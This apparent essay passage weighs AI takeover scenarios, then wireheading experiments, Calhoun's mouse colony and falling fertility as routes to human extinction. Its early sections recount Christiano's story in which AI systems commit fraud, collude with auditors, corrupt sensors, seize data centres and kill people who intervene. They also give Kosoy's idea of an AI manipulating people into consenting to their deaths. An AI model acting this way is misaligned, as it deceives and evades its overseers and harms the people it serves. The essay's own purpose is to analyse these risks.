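Christiano suggested that he and Shulman might disagree because they had different expectations about alignment in general. Someone who expects alignment to go well will think the most realistic failures are near misses, where people got the easy parts right and the systems don't kill anyone, while someone more pessimistic will think of complete failures. If he was right, the details of the scenario can't settle whether people survive it, because that depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

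### How the 2021 story ends

Two years later, Christiano described how the protection might fail. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is set in a world where AI systems run factories, investments and armies, and people can judge them only by their results. In the early years, the failures are easy to recognize. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. An AI running a factory colludes with the auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can make the messages from the city look fine.

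People fix these problems by checking more carefully. They penalize an AI whenever a fraud comes to light later, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that if one is attacked, a hundred others would catch it. When criminals start using untraceable drones, new laws and surveillance make someone answerable for every attack. People don't understand how these laws or the treaties between states work, but they can tell that the treaties more or less work because nobody is dying.

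The measure counts deaths, and for years it is accurate. People are healthier, better educated and happier in every way they can measure. Meanwhile, most factories now make parts for other factories, and machines have built the cameras, the communication networks and the systems that check them. Some AI systems are meant to warn people about hidden dangers, but they can always produce a frightening story, and eventually nobody can tell which stories are true.

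Then the checks fail, and the failure doesn't appear in any report. Machines insert security flaws into the sensors or destroy them faster than anyone can notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with endless images of perfect news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. As far as the machines can measure, everything is perfect, but people are "either dead or totally disempowered".

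Christiano leaves open which of the two happens to most people, which fits a system that optimizes sensor readings. The machines need to stop people from interfering, but after that the sensors will show the same perfect readings whether eight billion people are alive or none. Anyone who survives does so because the machines have no reason to kill them.

Christiano wrote that, compared with what he expected to happen, alignment is harder in this story, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The change from a slightly strange world to an unrecognizable one takes around three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought the danger would be much smaller if the change took longer, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

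The story also assumes that training leaves the systems trying to make things look good to people, so they have to corrupt every sensor at once. Christiano mentions that an AI might instead care only about the data that go into its own training. It would then need to seize only the machines it runs on, and things would probably go wrong earlier. He doesn't describe what would happen to people in this version. They might be safer, because the AI would need less from the rest of the world once it had secured its hardware, but it would still have to stop anyone who tried to get the hardware back.

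### Owners on paper

Christiano gave a less violent picture the same year in an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. He asked listeners to imagine someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions that somehow never have any effect. The person doesn't know whom to talk to, can't find out what is happening, and can't hold anyone responsible. Christiano called this his default picture of failure, in which the world gradually goes wrong as people understand less and less of it.

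In this scenario people are alive and still own things, at least legally. This would happen if AI systems achieved one goal on Christiano's original list, increasing people's wealth on paper, but failed at a harder one, increasing their real control over resources.

But he thought things would stay peaceful mainly because people wouldn't push back very hard. Unless people were very careful, AI systems would run most of the important armies. He imagined 10 billion people alongside perhaps 100 billion AI systems as capable as a human, enough to crush them easily. If people became very unhappy and tried to turn the systems off, the result could be manipulation or violent conflict.

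This complicates the hope that people might notice a slow loss of control and reverse it. They can still correct the systems if they notice early. But once the machines have taken over the armies, trying to correct them could get people killed, and a population that never noticed might be more likely to survive. People who did notice might then have to choose between accepting the loss of control and risking their lives to regain it.

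### What would it cost to keep people alive?

Even a system that has no use for people might leave them alone if it gave up very little by doing so. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. Plants and animals contain energy that it could use, and if it built a structure around the sun to collect all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence that could compete with it. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and which are still around because some people like them.

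Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guessed an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. Keeping people alive would set the AI back mainly by slowing its industrial development, since developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year, which is very little if the AI goes on to use the resources of many galaxies.

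The AI wouldn't have to care much about people to spare them, because doing so would take so few resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that human societies willingly spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment and respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He knew of no intelligent system that could be relied on to care nothing about the civilization that created it.

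On the worry about a rival superintelligence, he also thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to leave almost no chance of serious trouble from people. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every human being would still take very little of the AI's resources.

Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. But people might survive in grim conditions, because preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping them in a shelter while the oceans boiled. Scanning their brains and running the scans on computers might take the fewest resources of all.

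Greenblatt also lists reasons why a slight concern for people might not be enough to keep them alive. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to it. Several AI systems might be competing for resources, and Christiano thought such conflict was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Or the AI might never act on its concern. Human organizations are very bad at carrying out small tasks that take little effort but have nothing to do with their main work, and an AI might have the same weakness.

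The argument that an AI would spare people because keeping them alive takes few resources works best if its goals have nothing to do with people. In the whimper scenario, the systems optimize measures of human welfare, so their goals depend on how people affect the score. Suppose a system has reduced complaints to one a year for every million people. With eight billion people, it still receives 8,000 complaints a year. It could look after everyone with a billionth of its resources, but people cause all the complaints it has left to eliminate. A slight fondness for people would have to compete with the system's main goal.

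The same reasoning suggests that people would survive under a system that maximizes total satisfaction, since it would use most of its resources on whatever it counts as satisfied people. These might not be people in the ordinary sense. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but if it replaced humanity with an "optimized" copy, he would still say it had killed us. He compares this to people who preserve nature but change it so that wild animals no longer suffer. A reader of Greenblatt's post guessed that if any effect of our training survived a takeover, it would mostly lead to crude simulations of humans that praise the AI all day.

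Greenblatt goes further and counts some changes to living people as death, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain so that they strongly approve of it. A system maximizing reported satisfaction might do something very similar. Greenblatt thinks this rewiring is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably prefer something less specific than the state of the people who happen to be alive. That reason is less reassuring in the whimper scenario, where people have built the systems to raise measures like reported satisfaction. By the definition used here, people with rewired brains are still alive. People therefore disagree about extinction partly because they disagree about what it means for a person to survive, and a forecast of "extinction" may include worlds where people are healthy but their minds have changed beyond recognition.

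Hobson's argument that human existence is a very specific state of the world is strongest if an AI is choosing among all possible worlds, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the highest-scoring one contained human beings. But an AI would start from a world with eight billion people in it. One commenter under Soares's post suggested that an AI might learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would never create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone. If that is right, people could survive even if the AI wasn't aiming to keep them alive. Both this suggestion and Hobson's assumption that AI systems will pursue their measures without limit are guesses about how those systems will turn out.

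### Could people agree to their own end?

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, suggested a way for humanity to die out that a ban on killing might not prevent. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, she wrote that an AI could take over mostly by persuading and manipulating people. It would physically get rid of them only as an "afterthought", once it was in control and had machines to do the work that people used to do. The AI wouldn't need an army, because everyone might agree to voluntary "euthanasia", possibly without understanding what that meant. Any violence might be mostly between humans.

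For example, people might sign up for a procedure that they believe will move their minds into a computer, but that only kills them. If the developers had forbidden the AI to kill anyone without consent, it would have a reason to obtain consent, and it could count signed forms as easily as complaints. Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed decision to end the species, but the people in Kosoy's example wouldn't be informed. Under the definition used here, humanity would be extinct in either case.

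There is no evidence that AI could persuade people to do anything like this. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested only opinions and donations, where people have far less at stake. People would accept a false promise of a longer or better life more easily than an open invitation to die, and a system could spend decades persuading them instead of minutes. Even so, it would have to convince practically everyone. If 99.99% of eight billion people agreed, the remaining 800,000 would be the hardest to persuade. The AI would then have to use force or ask for something people give up more easily than their lives, such as having children.

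## Does artificial reward make animals and people neglect their own survival?

People could also die out without anyone killing them, because they stopped looking after themselves. In the usual scenario, a wireheaded population lies in bliss with electrodes in their brains until they starve. This idea comes largely from experiments on rats. Some rats did choose artificial reward over food and starve, but only when they had very little time to eat.

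### Rats that worked for electricity

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. He had implanted an electrode in the rat's brain and was using a hand-held button to give it quarter-second pulses of current in an open area. The rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024). He and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then gave rats a lever that delivered the pulse. In 1954 they reported that rats would press it continually with no reward other than stimulation of the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain. The stimulation was about as strong a reward as natural ones, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

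Later experiments produced more extreme behaviour. According to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. The rats' response depended heavily on where the electrode was. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats worked for stimulation from 36, avoided it from 11, and showed no clear reaction to the other 29.

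Some of the most dramatic results come from stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of this research, reports that rats will run uphill over hurdles and endure foot shocks to stimulate it, and will press a lever for a day or more until they drop from exhaustion. It also includes an unpublished story about macaques that wouldn't let go of the stimulation control until a mechanic pulled it away with a motor built to retract an aircraft's landing gear.

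This evidence shows how hard an animal will work for stimulation while it is available, but an animal that crosses an electrified floor to get it might still stop to eat.

### When do rats starve?

In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats about an hour a day with two levers. One lever produced food, which the rats could get at no other time, and the other stimulated their brains. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had first found the effect, kept pressing for food.

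The time limit matters because it forces the rat to choose between food and stimulation. Suppose a rat needs half an hour a day to eat enough. If it has only an hour with the levers, it starves if it spends more than half of it on stimulation. With access to both levers all day, it can spend 23 and a half hours on stimulation, or 98% of the day, and still eat enough.

Rats with unlimited time to stimulate their brains mostly still eat. Valenstein and Beer (1964) let rats stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks, and the rats kept eating and maintained their weight. Frank, Pritchard and Stutz (1981) took rats that had deprived themselves of food in short sessions and gave them continuous access to both food and stimulation, and the rats no longer deprived themselves.

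Bozarth and Wise (1985) let rats inject themselves with cocaine or heroin at any time for 30 days. About 90% of the cocaine rats died, compared with 36% of the heroin rats, and the cocaine rats lost a lot of weight and stopped grooming. But cocaine suppresses appetite and can kill directly, so it's hard to say how many of these deaths were due to the reward itself. Electrical stimulation tests the effect of reward more cleanly, and in those experiments the risk of starvation seems to depend heavily on how much time the animal has.

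Rats also give up pressing soon after the current stops. If people reacted the same way, a failure of the stimulation would leave them free to look for food, although they might no longer know how to get it.

### People with electrodes

Very few people have been able to stimulate their own reward circuits. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a case from 1963, in which the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his group at Tulane University implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain. The man could activate electrodes with a lever and a button, and the researchers varied which electrode each control activated. Some electrodes were "rewarding" and others "aversive".

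In 1972, Moan and Heath described a young man who pressed a button to stimulate his own brain up to about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took it away. The experiment is now notorious because the researchers were trying to change his sexual orientation.

The case closest to self-neglect is that of a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986). The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she used it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Sometimes she asked relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

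This is evidence that stimulation can lead someone to neglect herself, though she could at least sometimes recognize the problem and ask for help. None of these three people starved, and all had other people around. Doctors publish cases like these because they are unusual, so we can infer little from them about how an ordinary person would react.

Reward stimulation might even lead some people to take better care of themselves. *The Convergence Model* contrasts the energy of a self-stimulating rat with the weak motivation of people with severe depression, and discusses stimulating the medial forebrain bundle to treat them. If the treatment works, a patient may start cooking and seeing friends again.

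### Wanting without liking

A rat that presses 5,000 times an hour may want the next pulse very badly without enjoying it. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge built their theory of addiction on the difference between liking, which is the pleasure a reward gives, and wanting, which is the urge to get it. Repeated drug use can make the brain's wanting system more sensitive without doing the same to liking.

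Critics objected that the theory requires drugs to become less enjoyable as addiction develops, and that there is little evidence for this. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge agree about the evidence but say that the theory never required enjoyment to fall. If wanting rises and liking stays the same, the gap between them still grows.

Experiments with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, support the distinction between wanting and liking. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more of it, but doesn't reliably change how much they like it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that drugs that block dopamine reduced how much people wanted food or another dose of a drug, but not how pleasant they said it was. It also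 cautions that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is. The two often diverge because of artificial interference or addiction, and binges on addictive drugs cause lasting changes only in "susceptible individuals".

The effect of an AI system would therefore depend on what it optimizes. If it is scored on how often people come back, it can raise its score by increasing wanting, whether or not they enjoy anything. If it is scored on how happy people say they are, it has to increase liking, which may be harder. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuit for liking as small and fragile, and the one for wanting as large and robust. The people who grew attached to an AI companion while liking it less may have shown a mild form of this separation between wanting and liking. Wanting is also more likely to lead to self-neglect, because it pulls people away from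 other things they need to do.

But pleasure with too little wanting could be deadly too. In 1989, Berridge and colleagues reported that rats stopped eating after losing nearly all their dopamine, though their faces still showed normal signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. The rats would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them by tube.

Most people who try an addictive drug don't become dependent on it. In a US survey from the early 1990s, about 23% of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent on it at some point. The figure was about 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 32% for tobacco, though a later survey with a narrower definition of a smoker put the tobacco figure at about two-thirds. So even very strong rewards usually leave many people able to carry on with their lives.

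Wireheading could be harder to resist than any of these drugs. Drugs cost money, wear off and often make people ill, and many users have jobs and families that pull them away. A system could tune stimulation to each person and supply it free at all hours. The survey figures are good evidence that not every strong reward captures everyone who tries it, but we can't infer from them what share of people would resist a much better one.

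### Beetles on beer bottles

In the wild, nobody feeds an animal that a false reward has misled. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which were shiny and had rows of small bumps, much like a female's wing cases. When they put four bottles on the ground, six males mounted them, and none left until someone pulled him off. Ants attacked one male while he was on a bottle.

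Biologists use the term "evolutionary trap" for cases where an animal relies on a cue that used to lead to food, safety or a mate, but the environment has changed and the cue now leads to something worse. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap that involves choosing a place to live. Wireheading would fit the broader term well, because pleasure usually comes from things that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and an electrode supplies the pleasure without those things.

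In their 2002 review, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman argued that a trap can cause extinction if the population falls below a critical size before it adapts. *Wild canids and the ecological traps facing the climate change and deforestation* raises the same worry about wild dogs in the Amazon, where the habitat may change faster than they can adapt. A 2013 review by Robertson, Rehage and Sih stressed that a trap gets worse if the cue becomes more attractive, following it becomes more harmful, or both.

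Invented numbers make it easy to work out whether a population adapts before it dies out. Suppose 1% of animals inherit a resistance to the trap, and that resistant animals leave 1.2 offspring each on average while trapped ones leave 0.5.

| Generation | Population starting at 10,000 | Population starting at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,410 | 141 |
| 7 | 436 | 44 |
| 10 | 629 | 63 |
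| 20 | 3,834 | 383 |

Both populations recover in theory, but a bad winter or a disease could easily wipe out one that falls to 44 animals. If no animal were resistant at the start, both populations would die out.

More detailed models give similar results. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) simulated a network of linked populations and found that traps did the most damage when they made up much of the habitat, were very attractive and greatly reduced survival or reproduction. *Modeling ecological traps for the control of feral pigs* (Dexter and McLeod, 2015) found that a trap can also reduce the population around it. It modeled an area where people kill pigs next to one where they don't. Pigs keep moving from the crowded safe area into the emptier dangerous one, so numbers fall in both.

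How an animal comes to prefer something also affects whether its descendants escape a trap. According to *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an evolution experiment, a trap is very stable if the preference is directly genetic. It is less stable if animals learn to prefer the habitat they grew up in, because a few end up in the better habitat by mistake and their offspring prefer it. People learn many of their preferences from the families and communities that raise them. A small community that avoided stimulation might therefore raise children who also avoided it, though they could still take it up later.

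The beetles are good evidence that strong instincts can lead animals into pointless and dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence about people, because people can work out that a bottle isn't a mate and tell one another.

### Did Calhoun's mice die of plenty?

The best-known story about abundance leading to extinction is that of Universe 25, a mouse experiment by John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health. On 9 July 1968, he put four pairs of mice into a walled square about 2.6 metres across. It had no predators, and it had enough water for about 6,000 mice and enough food for more than 9,000. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (Gwizdałła and Duś, 2026) is the source for most of the figures below, and the number alive on day 1,444 comes from *The Scientist*.

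| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Eight mice enter the pen |
| 104 | The first litter is born |
| 315 | There are 620 mice, and growth slows |
| 560 | The population peaks at about 2,200 |
| 600 | The last births take place |
| 1,444 | 122 mice are still alive |

Calhoun (1973), in *From Mice to Men*, blamed the decline on a breakdown in social life. Young mice had no free territory to move into, and the older males wore themselves out defending theirs. Nursing mothers became aggressive and drove their young away too early. Many mice in the last generation never learned to court or mate, and Calhoun called these sleek, unscarred mice "the beautiful ones".

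The "beautiful ones" in Calhoun's Universe 25 mouse colony ate, drank, slept and groomed, and Calhoun writes that the mice eventually died of old age. The colony disappeared because births stopped, so even if the experiment were perfectly reliable, it would give no evidence about whether contented animals starve.

Calhoun's mouse experiment is also weak evidence that abundance stops animals from breeding. The mice had plenty of food, but they were extremely crowded and couldn't leave. Calhoun had no matching colony with plenty of both food and room, so he couldn't separate the effects of abundance from those of crowding. He himself didn't blame abundance. According to the historians Adams and Ramsden (2017), he always maintained that the problem was badly divided space rather than density alone.

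Other mouse colonies didn't follow the same course. In another experiment in the 1960s, a colony started from four strains of mice reached 60 to 85 mice per square foot, compared with roughly 30 per square foot of floor in Universe 25. Few pups survived, but the population stayed stable, and mice bred normally after moving to less crowded pens. In a later experiment with a different strain, the colony settled at a low density and never became overcrowded.

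Disease or inbreeding could explain the collapse just as well as social breakdown does. Calhoun's team cleaned the pen only every six weeks to two months and never sterilized it, and an infection can leave animals infertile. The colony descended from just four pairs, probably of one inbred strain. Raising some of the last pups in a healthy colony would have helped tell these explanations apart, because inherited damage would have remained, while pups harmed only by their upbringing might have recovered.

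In one of Calhoun's earlier rat colonies, the last eight rats failed to conceive even after he had removed the others. He took this as a sign of lasting social damage, but it fits the other explanations too.

Gwizdałła and Duś tried to simulate Calhoun's Universe 25 mouse colony and found the early growth hard to match. Only a few dozen of several thousand simulated colonies came within 20 mice of both the total and the number of adults on day 315, and some colonies died out early. They reproduced the later decline fairly well, but they did so with rules that made mice breed less as the pen filled up and never let an individual recover. The simulation can therefore show at most that Calhoun's account is consistent with the population curve, not that it is true. Gwizdałła and Duś also point out that Calhoun ran the experiment only once and left out many of the numbers a proper model would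 need.

Applying the result to people is harder still. After Calhoun presented his findings in London, the anatomist J. Z. Young warned him to be very cautious about moving from mice to men. Calhoun replied in *From Mice to Men* that scientists should assume a principle holds for all species until someone shows a difference. Yet he expected crowding to have the opposite effect on people from the one it had on his mice. He thought people would have more children, because crowding would interfere with the complex thinking that leads couples to limit their families.

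### Who does the feeding?

Self-neglect is fatal only if nobody else provides care. In Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment, rats starved because they chose stimulation over food and nobody intervened. The rats without dopamine wanted food even less, but they lived because the researchers fed them. Hospitals keep unconscious people alive for years in much the same way.

An AI that scores points for people's reported happiness usually has a reason to provide food and nursing, because dead people can't report being happy. Suppose it gets 10 points a day for each person in permanent bliss, and a person who stops eating would live for about 40 days. It would get 400 points if it let the person starve and almost 110,000 if it fed them for 30 years. Unless food and nursing take up an enormous share of its resources, the system does better by feeding people. It would gain nothing by imposing the one-hour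 limit that made the rats starve.

That reason disappears if the system needs a good result on only one survey, or if its measure can stay high without living people. But these dangers come from how the system counts, and would exist even if people looked after themselves perfectly.

People might also die because no single AI system is responsible for keeping them alive. In Christiano's scenario, many systems optimize different targets. One might manage people's mood, another food deliveries and a third hospital costs. If the first made people stop eating and the third saved money by denying them treatment, they could die even though each death lowered the first system's score. But starvation takes weeks and is easy to see, so anyone who hadn't yet accepted stimulation would have a strong reason to refuse it. If 1% of eight billion people refused and looked after themselves, 80 million would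 remain.

Slower kinds of neglect are more likely to continue. Someone in constant bliss might stop exercising or ignore a lump, and their happiness score would stay high until they became seriously ill, so a system with a short planning horizon might not intervene. People could then die at 60 instead of 80. That would be a terrible loss, but the population could still last indefinitely if enough people had children first.

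Wireheading threatens the species mainly because people might stop having children. A system can keep people fed and clean without their cooperation, and perhaps without their noticing, but unless it can also stop ageing, someone still has to have children for the species to survive.

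## Could a contented humanity stop having children?

A population that AI systems feed, nurse and keep happy still dies out if it has too few children. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, estimate that two-thirds of people already live in countries with too few births to keep the population steady. This happened without any AI system trying to bring it about. Today's low birth rates would be enough to end the species if they spread everywhere and lasted for many centuries.

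### How long would it take?

Replacement fertility, the rate at which a population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, is about 2.1 births per woman. It is slightly above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, and because a few children die before they can have children of their own. This gives a simple rule:

next generation = this generation × births per woman / 2.1

At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is 71% as large as the one before. The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to the UN press release in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). After one generation at 1.5 births there would be 5.9 billion, and after two 4.2 billion. With 30 years to a generation, the rule gives these times:

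| Births per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years until 1 million people are left | Years until 10,000 are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 1,750 | 2,650 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 800 | 1,200 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 360 | 550 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 280 | 425 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 190 | 285 |

The rule overstates the early decline, because a population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls. The large generations born earlier are still having children, and older people are living longer. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, accounted for this by tracking every age group in every country in five-year steps. They followed the UN's projection to 2100, then assumed that all countries would gradually move to the same birth rate while life expectancy rose to 100.

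If that common rate is 1.2 births, East Asia's level when they wrote, the world's population falls below a billion in 2340. Under the simple rule, this would take little more than a century. After that, the two methods nearly agree. The population halves again in 40 years in the detailed projection, by 2380, and in 37 years under the simple rule. If it kept halving every 40 years, about 10,000 people would be left around the year 3000. At 1.5 births, the population would fall below a billion about 60 years later than at 1.2.

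Small differences in fertility lead to very large differences in population over such periods. Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov calculated in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* that the world would have 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 if fertility settled at about 1.5 children per woman, and 33 to 37 billion if it settled at about 2.5.

None of these researchers predicts extinction. Spears and colleagues say their method wasn't designed to describe a very small human population. Geruso and Spears (2023) apply the same line of Eliot's to falling birth rates in their chapter *With a Whimper*. They don't expect the decline to follow the same arithmetic until the last couple has one child. They worry that a few centuries of decline could leave a few million or a few hundred million people, and that a disaster could then kill them all.

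### Where births stand now

The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), which summarizes its latest population projections, puts world fertility at 2.3 births per woman. It projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Budget cuts have delayed the next edition from 2026 to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

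Births have since fallen faster than the UN expected in several countries. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick have used recent birth records to lower the UN's fertility figure for 2026 from 2.23 births per woman to at most 2.19, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They calculate that the global replacement rate is about 2.20 rather than 2.1, since mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. On these figures humanity has just dropped below replacement, though they accept that the gap is within the margin of error. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion in 2056.

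The risk of extinction depends much more on how low fertility can fall, and whether it recovers, than on whether world population peaks in 2056 or 2084. Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 it was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran.

South Korea's fertility rate, the world's lowest, fell to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025 (BusinessWorld, *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*). The statistics ministry counted 254,300 births in 2025, 6.7% more than the year before (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). Births may rise further, because marriages, which usually precede births by a year or two, rose by 8.1% (Free Malaysia Today, *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*, 2026). But even at a rate of 0.80, each generation would be 38%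 as large as the last.

A rise like South Korea's can also come from timing. The usual fertility rate adds up the births at each age in a single year. If women start having children at 33 instead of 28, the rate drops while they wait and recovers when they catch up, even if every woman has as many children as before. Geruso and Spears therefore prefer to count how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. In their 2026 article, they find that policies to encourage births can change the yearly rate a lot without changing the lifetime number much.

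Among women born since 1950, the average number of children over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records, and in none of them has it climbed back above 2. Geruso and Spears use this to argue that no natural force pulls fertility back to replacement. No one chooses a country's average, which results from couples' separate decisions about how many children to have.

I find this convincing for the coming decades, but much less so for the centuries that extinction would take. The record can only include women old enough to have finished having children, so it covers women born over roughly 30 years, which is one generation. At 1.0 births per woman, fertility would have to stay low for 18 generations. The 27 countries also share much of their culture and technology, so they aren't 27 independent tests.

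Spears and colleagues cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of world fertility still being below replacement in 2300. Spears and colleagues also calculate that if fertility begins to return to replacement in 2125, the population will settle at about 8 billion. If the return begins in 2175, the population will settle at between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had gone. The 50-year delay would mean that billions fewer people ever live, but low birth rates alone would not endanger the species.

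### How few people are too few?

A population can be doomed well before it reaches zero. In a very small one, relatives have children together, one epidemic can kill most of the young, and chance alone can leave too few women. Biologists call the smallest population likely to persist for a stated period the minimum viable population.

Estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself differ by a factor of several hundred. Ian Franklin's 1980 rule of thumb is that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety for the long run. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) collected published estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200. For humans, some of the most specific figures come from studies of voyages to other stars. Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a crew travelling for 6,300 years and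 found that 98 people could be enough if strict rules kept close relatives from having children together. Cameron Smith (2014) allowed for a catastrophe on the way and recommended about 40,000.

The choice between these figures matters less than one might expect. At 1.0 births per woman, humanity would fall to 40,000 people after about 500 years and to 100 after about 740. But a shrinking population would also be old. If fertility stayed at 1.2, Spears and colleagues project 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, so fewer than 4,000 of the last 10,000 people would be of working age, and fewer still could have children. The last 10,000 might also be scattered across several continents.

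These estimates also assume that the survivors have children when they can. Even a billion people will die out if they don't want children. A few thousand who want large families can recover, and at 3 births per woman, 10,000 people would become 8.2 billion in about 1,150 years.

### Do phones and AI companions reduce births?

Phones can't have caused most of the fall so far. Fertility in France has been falling since the 1700s, and the world average dropped from about 5 in 1950 to about 2.5 in the early 2010s, when most people still had no smartphone. Phones might explain part of the recent acceleration, which has happened in countries with very different economies and governments. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered phones along with housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy and changing norms, and concluded that none of these is enough to explain the decline by itself.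 Their own explanation, which they call speculative, is that modern societies have increased the economic and social disadvantages of having a large family and reduced those of having no children.

It is hard to learn much from the fact that phone use rose while births fell, because many other things changed in the same years. Researchers get better evidence by comparing places that received a technology at different times for reasons unrelated to anyone's family plans:

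- La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied the spread of the television network Globo across Brazil. Its soap operas mostly showed small families, and women in areas that could receive it were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year.
- Guldi and Herbst (2017) found that the spread of broadband explained at least 7% of the fall in teenage births in the United States between 1999 and 2007.
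- Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019) found the opposite in Germany for highly educated women over 25, who had more children if they had fast internet, probably because it let them work from home.

So the same technology can reduce births in one group and increase them in another. The effects are also small compared with the fall in births that extinction would require. A 5% fall takes fertility from 2.1 to 2.0, while a fall to 1.0 would be more than 50%.

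The Brazilian result is the most relevant to a society run by AI, because the soap operas seem to have worked by showing people a different kind of family. An AI system could do something similar by accident. If it recommended whatever kept each user satisfied this week, and childless characters happened to be more entertaining, it might change what millions of people consider a normal life.

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether AI companions affect relationships or births. Single people have more reason to use AI companions, so a survey that finds many single users can't show whether being single or using the companion came first. Randomized trials can avoid this problem, but the month-long trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues didn't count new relationships or births, and a month is far too short to study either.

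### Would the people who keep having children take over?

In 2006 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that virtual pleasures might stop intelligent species from spreading through space. His essay *Why We Haven't Met Any Aliens* offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy seems old and large enough for many civilizations but we have seen no sign of any. Miller describes, in effect, an evolutionary trap in which a species learns to fake the things that used to lead to descendants, such as sweet food, attractive faces and the respect of others, faster than it can evolve resistance to the fakes. In his account, most intelligent species gradually devote more to their pleasures and less to their children until they die out.

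The lack of any sign of aliens is weak evidence for this, because it has many other possible explanations, including that life rarely begins. The most useful part of Miller's essay is his prediction that some families will resist the temptation because of their temperament or beliefs. Their descendants would inherit some of that resistance and eventually make up the whole population. He imagines the survivors as serious, hard-working parents who abhor virtual entertainment.

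Jason Collins and Lionel Page illustrate a version of this idea with numbers. Suppose ten women have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 children. The average woman has two children, but the average child grows up in a family with 3.2 children, because more of the children come from large families. If the tendency to have a large family is partly genetic, the next generation will tend to have larger families than the last.

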